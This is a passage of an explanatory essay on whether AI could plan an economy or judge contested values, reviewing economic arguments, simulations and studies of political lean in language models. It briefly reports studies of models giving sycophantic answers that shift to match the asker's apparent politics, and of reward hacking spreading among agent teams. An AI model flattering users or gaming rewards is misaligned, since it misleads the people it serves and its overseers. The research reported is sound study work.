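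Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local. People may remain better at reading faces or handling rare cases with little data. Even if machines made every decision, a distant controller might respond too slowly, which is why vehicles on Mars must often act without waiting for instructions from Earth. Laws may require a human decision, and people may want one, for example from a judge passing sentence. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think such cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

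### Know-how that nobody has recorded

Critics who emphasise tacit knowledge question the assumption that AI can obtain what people know. The AI company Thinking Machines agrees with them. In a Wall Street Journal report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek, it describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and argues that a centralised intelligence would have the same trouble gathering it as a central planner would.

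Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who meets a business owner asking for more time to repay a loan. She senses that something is wrong, perhaps from his posture or the rhythm of his speech, but cannot list the signs. The essay concedes that driving once seemed to depend on tacit knowledge of this kind, and that cars now drive themselves. It argues that the bank manager's skill is different because she interprets what people mean, has her own reputation at stake, and affects the conversation by taking part in it.

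A more capable AI could resolve much of this. The bank needs a system that predicts as well as she does which borrowers will repay, even if it doesn't experience the meeting as she does, and the bank can test its predictions by counting defaults. An AI system could also conduct the interview and learn from how people respond.

The essay's better argument is about data. Somebody decides what to record, and may keep the transcript and the accounts but leave out the handshake. If the handshake mattered, a more powerful system trained on the same records would still miss it. More sensors would help, though they would cost money and reduce privacy. But somebody would first have to suspect that handshakes were worth recording. This problem seems likely to shrink as AI improves, but never quite disappear.

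### Facts that only a trial can produce

Other critics argue that some of the knowledge a planner needs does not exist yet. In 1979 Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched the Walkman although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The Cosmos Institute essay argues that no number of such surveys would have led to the Walkman, since people came to want one partly because it existed.

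Davidson quotes the economists Phelan and Wenzel (2023), who think planning would require "an artificially intelligent entrepreneur" able to think outside the box. Davidson replies that AI "is the box", because it learns only from the past, and he cites research suggesting that language models could not generalise beyond their training data. More recent evidence weakens this part of his argument. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a column from the Dutch pension investor APG that also rejects Sandbu's conclusion, notes that AI is solving mathematical problems that researchers had failed to solve for decades.

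Mathematicians can check a proof without asking whether anybody wants it, but the success of a new product depends on customers. Sony's Akio Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and a capable AI might have noticed them too and proposed the Walkman. Sony would still have had to sell some to find out whether people wanted it. More intelligence can improve such guesses and reduce the number of failures, but it does not remove the need for trials.

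A planner could run trials, so the remaining question is who should choose which ones to run. APG points out that in a market, millions of companies, investors and customers decide separately which ideas to fund and which failures to give a second chance. Suppose ten investors each have a 10 per cent chance of backing an odd but excellent idea. If they judge independently, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will back it. A single planner three times as likely as any of them to see its merit has only a 30 per cent chance of backing it. The ten investors will also waste more money on bad ideas, and if they all follow the same adviser, most of their advantage disappears. A planner who understood this could deliberately fund some ideas it expected to fail, but it would then be copying what a market does without central direction.

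In Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, the economist Craig Pirrong makes a related objection to Sandbu, who wants AI to learn people's preferences from the prices of vast numbers of transactions. Pirrong points out that if AI allocates everything, those transactions will never take place. A planner could avoid this by setting prices and letting people spend their incomes as they liked, as Lange proposed, but its knowledge of what people chose would then depend on leaving those choices to them.

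### Reasons to tell the truth

A planner also needs people to report honestly. Pirrong argues that even within a company, employees know a great deal that their employer does not, and that firms design their accounts and pay schemes partly to get them to reveal it. He questions why AI would find this easy if firms find it hard.

Davidson recounts how General Motors tried in the early 1920s to turn local information into figures for head office. A downturn in 1924 revealed that the company had no reliable data on sales of its own cars. Its president, Alfred Sloan, set up a system of dealer reports and hired an outside firm to supply figures on new registrations.

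Modern technology would have solved Sloan's problem, since a car can now transmit its location and mileage. Wherever a sensor can replace a person's report, better AI leaves less room for lying. It helps less with plans, costs and abilities that nobody can observe directly. A more capable planner would give the cannery manager no more reason to admit that he can spare 10 tonnes of tin, and the manager could use his own AI system to write a convincing report.

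An AI system might help design rules that reward honesty. Pirrong describes how operators of American electricity grids already combine central calculation with scattered knowledge. Generators offer power and buyers bid for it, with prices that vary by place and time of day, and a computer program then works out which plants should run. He compares the arrangement to Lange's market socialism. The calculation is fully central, but the program depends on offers and bids from people who gain or lose money by them.

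None of these replies shows that control will stay as dispersed as it is now. A reader commenting under the Cosmos Institute essay accepts that AI will not produce a totally planned economy but argues that it could still produce a far more centralised one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also predict no more than this.

### A simulated contest

No country has let an AI plan its economy, but planning and markets can be compared in simulation. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a computational planner with two simulated markets in invented economies of 150 industries and 140 firms. The planner receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of demand, calculates how much each industry must produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices that rise when demand exceeds supply. The second market, called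 the "meta-market", has steadier prices and larger reserves.

A scoring program adds up 11 kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution and violations of rights. In the first ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for the meta-market. The planner also scored best in five more economies, and in another 100 that the author generated as a check. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left 8 per cent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 per cent under the ordinary market.

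Fernández Salguero warns against treating this as evidence that planning works better, and the design flaws he lists explain much of the result.

| Design choice | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| The program assigns firms to industries at random | In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 industries have no firm |
| No new firm can enter an industry | High prices cannot attract a producer to fill the gap |
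| Only the planner uses data on what each industry needs from the others | The planner and the firms do not face the same production problem |
| The program sets the planner's rights violations at zero | The planner cannot lose points for abusing its power |
| Innovation appears only as a penalty | Nobody can discover a new product or method |

The planner also receives a summary of each region's hidden local information, with some error added. Hayek asked how a planner could get such information, and here the program supplies it. The rule that favours essential goods gives the planner another advantage, because shortages of those goods are a main part of the score. A market with emergency stocks or rationing might have done much better in the fuel crisis.

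In one experiment in the simulation, people who exaggerated their needs ended up worse off on average than people who told the truth, and audits caught 91 per cent of the exaggerations. But the auditor had an independent estimate of what each person really needed, and a planner with a good enough estimate would hardly need people's reports.

An ordinary computer ran the whole comparison in about five seconds, so calculation was no obstacle here either. A fairer test would make the planner and the firms buy the same inputs, let firms enter empty industries, and give each person only the facts that someone in their position would have.

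### When machines do the trading

AI could also make markets worse at what Hayek valued them for. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole conference, Brunnermeier (2026) describes a problem he calls asymmetric understanding. Traders have always known different things, but they could usually explain them to one another. He argues that AI agents can learn how people think, but people may be unable to understand how the agents decide, even with full access to the agents' records.

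Rajan's *Discussion of Brunnermeier* summarises the usual reasoning that people can infer the information behind a price because they know how human traders behave. If AI agents set the price for reasons nobody can follow, that inference fails and prices become harder to interpret.

Hayek's tin users could respond to a higher price without knowing its cause, as long as a higher price usually meant that tin was scarcer. If trading by AI agents often pushed the price from $20 to $25 for a few days, a cannery would either keep changing its packaging for no good reason or learn to ignore the price and miss a real shortage.

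Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme case to prepare for and thinks AI's advantages in finance probably outweigh the dangers. He suggests, among other things, keeping some markets separate so that people have something to fall back on. His worry does not support central planning, because a planner that learned from market prices would be relying on the same unreliable signals.

Brunnermeier thinks that people may be unable to state an AI agent's aims fully or to verify them from outside. If he is right, a government that handed economic decisions to an AI planner could not be sure what the planner was trying to achieve. His view also casts doubt on Davidson's claim that machines are "simply not opportunistic" and that people who delegate decisions to them therefore need not fear a conflict of interest.

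### Larger organisations with fewer people in charge

Even if central control became more efficient, it might still be dangerous, because people who control more of the economy can also gain political power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that large firms can afford more lobbying, and that companies whose AI systems search and summarise the news may influence what the public discusses. They add that people may invest less in their own education if AI does the work they would have trained for, which could weaken democracy in the long run. They think the political danger depends more on whether anyone can hold the people in control to account than on centralisation itself.

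Roger Myerson, who shared a Nobel prize in 2007 for work on mechanism design, raises a similar worry, drawing on the history of jobs. *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, 2026) divides workers into networkers, who could work from home during the Covid-19 pandemic, and caretakers, who had to be there in person. Networkers receive text, data and images, apply what they know, and send something back. AI can learn to do this from examples, so their jobs are especially exposed.

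Earlier inventions had the opposite effect. Motors replaced muscles, while electric communication made people who could process information more useful. Large organisations hired many more of them in the twentieth century, and Myerson suggests that this growing, literate middle class may have helped democracy spread. If AI now replaces those people, fewer people could run larger companies and government departments. Myerson wants countries to strengthen the local foundations of their political institutions before that happens, and proposes taxing AI to subsidise human education.

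Myerson calls such predictions informed speculation, but the mechanism is plausible, and it affects the institutional checks that Madison relied on. When an order needs a thousand officials to carry it out, any of them can object, delay it or tell a journalist. If ten people can direct an AI system to carry it out instead, most of those informal checks disappear even if the constitution stays the same. APG imagines a single AI company that controls much of production and works closely with the government, and asks how different that would be from central planning.

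### Knowing enough and choosing the ends

An AI planner might one day know enough to run much of an economy well, but people would still need a separate reason to let it choose the economy's goals. Suppose it correctly forecasts that closing a steelworks will prevent 300 hospital stays and eliminate 1,000 jobs. Whether the plant should close also depends on how much a lost job matters relative to a hospital stay, which no forecast can determine. The plant should close if a lost job counts for 0.2 of a hospital stay, but stay open if it counts for 0.4.

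The same gap appears in the simulation, where the planner won under all 25 randomly drawn sets of weights for the 11 kinds of loss. Fernández Salguero points out that in any such weighted sum, enough extra output can make up for violating somebody's rights, which many people would reject whatever the weights. Daron Acemoglu raises a similar problem about AI systems whose behaviour conflicts with human objectives, asking "Which humans? Whose objectives?" (quoted in Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*).

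A planner's mistakes about facts tend to show, because shops run out of goods or hospitals fill up. But if it chooses the wrong goals, its figures may never reveal the mistake. If it decides that sleep in Tamburi matters very little, it has no reason to record how often dust keeps people awake, and the plan may be a success by the planner's own measures.

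## Whether an AI system can be trusted to judge contested values

An AI system could face this problem without running an economy. Suppose the people of Taranto gave every document about the steelworks to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and promised to accept its answer on how much illness a job is worth. The argument against doing this has four premises.

1. The system's training data and its developer's choices shape its outlook on values.
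2. The system cannot detect all of this influence by examining its own judgements.
3. No agreed test shows whether an answer to a contested value question is right, so nobody else can detect all of it either.
4. One system that answers hundreds of millions of people repeats the same lean in every answer.

A lean here means a steady preference for one side. It is a bias only if it departs from a standard of correct judgement, so people can often measure a lean without knowing whether it is a bias. If the premises hold, an AI judge with the final say would apply the same lean to everyone, with no opposite lean to offset it.

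Premise 1 is just as true of people, whose parents, schools and employers shape their values. Premise 2 resembles the bias blind spot, since a model that reviews its own answer relies on the same training that produced it. But outsiders can test a model far more thoroughly than a person. They can ask it the same question a thousand times, change only the name of the company or the nationality of the sick child, and compare the answers. A human judge would not answer that many versions, and would remember the earlier ones. Such tests can show that a model is inconsistent, but they can't show that it consistently gives jobs too little weight, because nobody knows the right weight.

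Premise 4 distinguishes an AI judge from another opinionated adviser. Suppose 300 million people ask for advice on a disputed question, and the adviser's lean changes the minds of 2 per cent of them. If they all ask the same system, 6 million people move in the same direction. If they ask 300,000 human advisers, half leaning each way, about 3 million people move in each direction and the balance of opinion hardly changes.

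### A crowd in one machine

One reply is that a language model is hardly a single judge, because it has learned from the writing of many millions of people and its answers might combine their views much as an average combines guesses of an ox's weight. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly argues that a model creates a social relationship between its users and the people who wrote its training texts, although users have the illusion of dealing only with a machine.

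An average depends on how much weight each person gets. Each of Galton's competitors handed in one card, whereas people contribute to training data in proportion to how much they write. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents. A hundred of them have each written 50 posts about its steelworks, and 70 per cent of this group want it closed. The other 900 have written one post each, and 40 per cent of them want it closed. Then 43 per cent of residents favour closure, but they wrote 65 per cent of the posts. A model that learned faithfully from the posts would misjudge the town. It would also miss anything residents said only in private, such as a complaint to a doctor.

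Developers then change the weights. They decide which texts to include, and they train the model further on ratings of its answers, usually given by a much smaller group of people who follow the company's instructions. The residents didn't make these choices, although the choices may well improve the result, for example by reducing the influence of people who constantly post abuse.

Markets and elections also weight people unequally. In Taranto, for example, the air purifier went to the man with more money. But people can refuse to pay a price or vote out a government. If a resident of Tamburi tells a chatbot that it undervalues her sleep, it may apologise, but it will give her neighbour the same answer tomorrow unless the developer changes the chatbot.

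In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) explains why better engineering does not remove this difficulty. A system might transparently pursue exactly the goal its designers set and still serve one group at another's expense. His example is predictive policing, where models learn from biased arrest records and the communities most affected have the least access to correcting the models. He concludes that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this, and that institutions have to keep answering these questions as circumstances change.

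An AI model may well contain more of a society's knowledge than any official does, which helps with the knowledge problem. But when a model combines people's values, someone else has decided how much each person's values count, and, unlike voters, people have no set date on which they can change the result.

### Which way the models lean

Researchers often measure political lean by giving models questionnaires designed for people. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models three such questionnaires, including 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Each model answered more like Democrats than Republicans on between 57 and 63 per cent of the Pew questions.

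They then took the 500 questions that divide the parties most and added a sentence about who was asking.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| "A progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "A conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher changed little, perhaps because they already assumed it. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked models to describe the person behind an unlabelled question, 94 per cent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. About 75 per cent of the time, the models also expected this person to want the answer that Democrats prefer. Part of the lean that earlier tests found may therefore be sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear.

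Törnberg and Schimmel add that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the Republican, and they take this as a sign of accommodation rather than a fixed ideology. This pattern is weaker evidence than the size of the swing, because a model that starts further left has to move further to reach any given position on the right.

A town could try to correct for a judge with a consistent bias. A judge whose verdict depends on who seems to be asking is harder to correct for, because whoever drafts the question then has much of the power over the verdict. If the steelmaker's lawyers drafted it, the model might give the answer they wanted and appear to have sincerely reasoned its way there.

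Other tests also find a lean to the left, though not in every model. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role play instead of a questionnaire and scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39. The exception, Grok, averaged slightly below zero, but its scores varied so much that this could be chance. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with parties' actual votes and found that the models were left-leaning or centrist, with a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.

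*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) looked at moral dilemmas instead of party politics. Most models gave more weight than a representative sample of Americans to the moral concerns that liberals stress, and less to those that conservatives stress. The gap was wider for more capable models from all the major developers. The author calls these results preliminary because they rely on one sample of people, but they give no reason to expect the lean to disappear as models improve.

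However, "left-leaning" is too simple a description. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people about 25 matters that American law often settles by asking what is reasonable. About half the people gave the amount they considered reasonable, and the rest gave an ideal amount. Each model answered each question 20 times. On several questions, the models' answers were more favourable to governments and companies than people's answers were.

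| What is reasonable? | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Months an employer can stop a former employee from working for competitors | 6 | 12 |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Likelihood that a company found liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

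Some of these gaps may come from knowledge rather than sympathy. American immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone, so the models' answers may reflect a rule that most of the public had never heard of. That doesn't explain the polluter question, where the models' answers were more trusting. Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates than to everyone else's. Patel and colleagues describe these patterns as suggestive and call for more research.

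None of these studies shows that the models are wrong. They compare models with Democrats, parties or average Americans, and the average American in 1800 would have been a poor guide to whether slavery was wrong. But someone who wants a model to decide for everybody would have to explain why its mixture of views should replace theirs, and the fact that training produced that mixture is a weak reason.

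### Ten models instead of one

A town that distrusted one model could consult ten and combine their answers. This helps only if the models have different biases, since averaging does not remove a bias they all share.

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 500 short moral cases. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all leading models at the time, matched the human majority in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. The models agreed with one another 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the people.

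The leading models' reasons were much more alike than people's. In 100 cases about everyday conduct, each person or model that judged an act wrong chose which of ten principles the act violated, such as honesty, respect or avoiding harm. If one judge chose avoiding harm and respect, and another chose avoiding harm and honesty, they shared one of the three principles mentioned, an overlap of 0.33. The average overlap was 0.69 among the leading models and 0.42 among people. Between people and models it was 0.35, although this figure includes some smaller models.

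Five annotators are too few to represent humanity, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Even so, a town that asks three models about a moral question will probably hear fewer kinds of reasons than one that asks three people. That matters because judges who agree on one case for different reasons may disagree on the next, and their disagreement could alert the town to something it had missed.

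The models in the reasonableness study also usually gave more uniform answers than people did. Nearly all of them answered 24 when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. On a few questions, including the detention of immigrants, their answers varied more than people's did.

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree simply because some questions are easy and others hard. Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of easy questions right and 10 per cent of hard ones, and half the questions are easy. Each is right half the time overall, so if we ignored difficulty, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on half the questions. The actual figure would be 82 per cent, even if neither model influenced the other.

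The same problem affected a well-known finding that models form an "Artificial Hivemind". In 2025 Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). About 80 per cent of the answers mentioned a river, but the rest used many other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier.

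Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the original study had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which were bound to look different. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still counted as highly similar. Pairs from the original study were highly similar two or three times as often, so some real similarity remained. It is unclear how much of this is peculiar to AI, because nobody had asked a matching group of people, many of whom would surely have thought of a river too. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, which suggests that a town consulting ten models could get a wider range of answers by asking better questions.

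### Mistakes in common

Agreement between models is most worrying when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For a set of 349 models answering questions with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

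Exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so human candidates would also share more mistakes than chance predicts. But mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. If a town chooses the ten best models, their errors may be less independent than those of ten mediocre ones.

Kim and colleagues also simulated what could happen if employers used such models to choose whom to interview. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the share would have been 0.3 per cent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuited to the job, since every firm had the same vacancy. For the others, applying to 20 firms would have been not much better than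 applying to a few.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even closer resemblance between models' forecasts. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave probabilities for 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated judges, three such models would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

That figure exaggerates the problem. Spiro measured an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Suppose one forecaster always says 40 per cent and another always says 60. Their errors are −0.6 and −0.4 if the event happens, and 0.4 and 0.6 if it doesn't, so the errors are perfectly correlated even though the forecasters have nothing in common.

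The direction of the mistakes is better evidence of shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, human forecasters on the same site had also erred in a similar pattern across five subjects, from health to geopolitics. Spiro suggests that the models inherited this pattern from human writing. Five subjects are too few to be sure, but premise 1 would lead us to expect this.

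### Whether AI systems can check one another

Shared mistakes would matter less if models could detect them. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers. The grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

Suppose an AI judge gets 10 of 100 factual questions wrong, and an AI reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none of them, two errors remain. If it shares six, it misses those and about one of the other four, so about seven remain. A reviewer with a different background, such as a furnace worker, might catch fewer errors overall but still be more useful for finding the ones the AI reviewer missed.

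AI systems might also pool information that none of them has alone, as Hayek's traders do. Galanis tested this in 1,772 small prediction markets. In each, three AI agents took turns trading a contract that paid out if an imaginary company made a large profit. The profit depended on the company's sales in three countries, and each agent had only some of the relevant information. Together, they always had enough to work out whether the contract would pay out.

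In the easiest setting, the contract paid out if sales were good in at least two of three countries, and each agent knew about one of them. Sales were good in all three. The first agent knows that sales were good in her own country, so she should put the chance of a payout at 75 per cent. The second can infer her information from the price, add his own, and conclude that the contract will pay.

The hardest setting is a version of a well-known puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The contract pays only if sales are good in exactly two countries, A, B and C, and each agent knows about two of the three. Sales are good everywhere, so the contract is worthless. The agents should reason as follows:

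- The first knows that B and C are good, so she puts the chance at 50 per cent. Her price tells the others that B and C are not both bad, since she would then have known that the contract was worthless.
- The second knows that A and C are good, and also says 50 per cent. Had C been bad, he would have worked out that B was good and that the contract would pay.
- The third knows only that A and B are good. From the second agent's price he can work out that C is good too, and that the contract is worthless.

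In the two easier settings, the typical market ended with a probability of nearly 1 on the right answer. This fell to 0.73 in a harder setting and to 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest. Letting the agents post comments, telling them to plan ahead and giving them more rounds made no detectable difference. More capable models did better on average, mainly because fewer of their markets were confidently wrong.

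In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These markets reached the right answer more often in the three easier settings but no more often in the hardest. There, markets that would have been confidently wrong tended to stay near 50 per cent, which is an improvement for anyone who relies on the price. People also struggle with more than two steps of this kind of reasoning. Developers have released several stronger models since April, and these may well solve a puzzle that has a definite logical answer.

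Galanis could reward his agents for moving the price towards the truth because he knew the truth. No one could reward a group of AI judges in this way for weighing jobs against health, because there is no known correct answer.

AI systems that work together can also pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents that seldom cheated alone often cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it.

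### Would better judges agree?

The argument so far has been about today's models. Some people expect much wiser judges to come to agree about values, in which case it might not matter which of them decided. Moral realists can hope for this, since careful thinkers who start from different views may reach the same truth, as mathematicians do.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He wanted the system to act where these improved wishes agreed and hold back where they did not.

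In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption, which they see in much work on AI, that rational agents would agree on one set of values if they talked for long enough under ideal conditions. They think societies have mostly managed by living with disagreement, through customs and institutions that differ from place to place. They want AI systems to fit the norms of the communities that use them, with authority spread among many bodies.

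The dispute is about whether people disagree over values because they lack information and time to think, or would still disagree if they had both. Philosophers have had more time to think than most people, and their lasting disputes support the view of Leibo and colleagues that disagreement would persist. But this evidence cannot settle the question, because nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions. Moral agreement among advanced AI systems would not settle it either, because it might result from similar training data.

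People who believe that moral views converge with enough reflection still need a way to tell when a judge has reflected enough. An AI system that claimed to have completed moral inquiry would sound the same whether or not it was right. Those who would defer to local norms face the problem that these norms have included slavery, and a system that adapted to every community's customs would have accepted it. Spreading authority helps only if people who suffer under a local custom can appeal to someone outside the community.

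The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what gives anyone the right to shape the values of the future, even with good intentions. He starts from *The Abolition of Man*, in which C. S. Lewis imagines a generation so skilled at moulding people that it can decide the values of everyone born later. Lewis called the few who would do this "the conditioners" and compared them to poultry-keepers. He thought they could avoid being tyrants only if they believed in objective morality, because it would bind them as well as the people they ruled.

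Carlsmith finds parts of the book careless, but he thinks people who build very powerful AI could end up in a similar position. A fair vote would not fully solve the problem. If every living adult helped choose an AI judge's values and the choice lasted for centuries, the voters would still be a tiny share of the people it affected. Refusing to choose may be no better, because on Yudkowsky's view an AI system built carelessly, for profit or out of curiosity, could be disastrous.

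Carlsmith hopes that people's tolerance and respect for values unlike their own will limit how they use such power, but he doesn't think this removes the worry. It does suggest a practical test of asking whether later generations could undo the choice, as Pennsylvania's Quakers eventually did over slavery. An AI judge whose values could never change would fail that test, however fairly people had chosen them.

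Farrell and Shalizi think debates of this kind start from a category error, which is to treat large models as agents in the making with aims of their own. They prefer to study them as "social technologies" that reorganise relationships among people, as markets, bureaucracies and democracy do. They also describe language models as producing text that only loosely approximates human reasoning, which is hard to accept given AI's recent results in mathematics.

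Comparing an AI system to a bureaucracy is still useful, because the comparison does not depend on how clever the system is. A bureaucracy with brilliant officials still needs rules about who may give it orders, who can see its files and where people can appeal. If the town of Taranto handed its decision to a model, it would also give power to the people who train the model, supply its documents and word the question, and the town would need to know who those people were.

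### What developers tell their models

Developers have begun to publish their own answers. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as models take more consequential actions, they must use judgement where instructions do not cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the new version includes a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

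*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed this principle would help the people of Taranto think about the steelworks and leave the judgement to them. A February 2025 version of the Model Spec had already committed OpenAI to "intellectual freedom", meaning people should be able to use AI to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Under that version, models also had to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly by default.

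In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the October version much like the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which include contested value questions.

Anthropic has a similar document for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political questions, to give the best case for different views when asked, and generally not to volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues, as a professional who deals with the public might do. Anthropic also accepts premise 4, warning that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than if one person did so.

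The constitution also gives very high priority, at least for now, to not undermining people's legitimate efforts to oversee and correct AI. Claude may object openly or decline to help, but it should not deceive the people responsible for it or try to escape their control. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it, much as premise 2 suggests.

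Both companies therefore present their models as advisers that don't make the decision, or at least not the final one. The measurements of lean show that even-handed advice is hard to give. Even a perfectly even-handed model would need to tell which questions are contested. Few people would want it to give both sides of slavery equal respect, and most would want it to do so for the steelworks, but people disagree about whether many questions in between have more than one reasonable answer. Whoever decides which of those questions count as contested makes a value judgement for every user.

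OpenAI also draws the line. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes control of AI being "concentrated in the hands of a few". Yet under the Spec, OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, businesses direct their own applications within them, and users have the least authority. A resident of Tamburi who never uses the system has no place in this order. Under the value of care, models are asked to attend to the people their work affects, but those people have no way to insist on it.

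### Using AI inside human institutions

Members of the public could help write the rules an AI system follows. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, and the researchers trained a model on the principles that won wide support. About half of the ideas in those principles overlapped with Anthropic's rules at the time. The public's model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than a model trained on Anthropic's rules, and the two models had about the same political lean.

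The researchers left out proposals that divided the participants, including some on whether the common good should come before individual preferences. This was a sensible way to find common ground, but it meant the public had the least influence on the most divisive questions.

AI can also help people work through a disagreement themselves. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election, which chose the drafts to show the group. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system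 revised it.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also took account of criticism from the minority, which a simple majority vote would have ignored. A popular statement may still be vague or mistaken, and agreement that follows skilful wording might not last. Bias in the drafting model could also affect the drafts. But every member could read the draft, object to it and vote against it, which they could not do with a final verdict.

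Taranto could use AI in this way without accepting its estimate of what a job is worth. One system might search the hospital records and collect the Genoa plant's figures on how much coil it needs. Several others, from different companies, might each draft a compromise for residents and steelworkers to amend. The town would still have to decide whom to invite. If the people of Tamburi stayed at home, as most of them did in 2013, the systems would be looking for common ground among everybody else.
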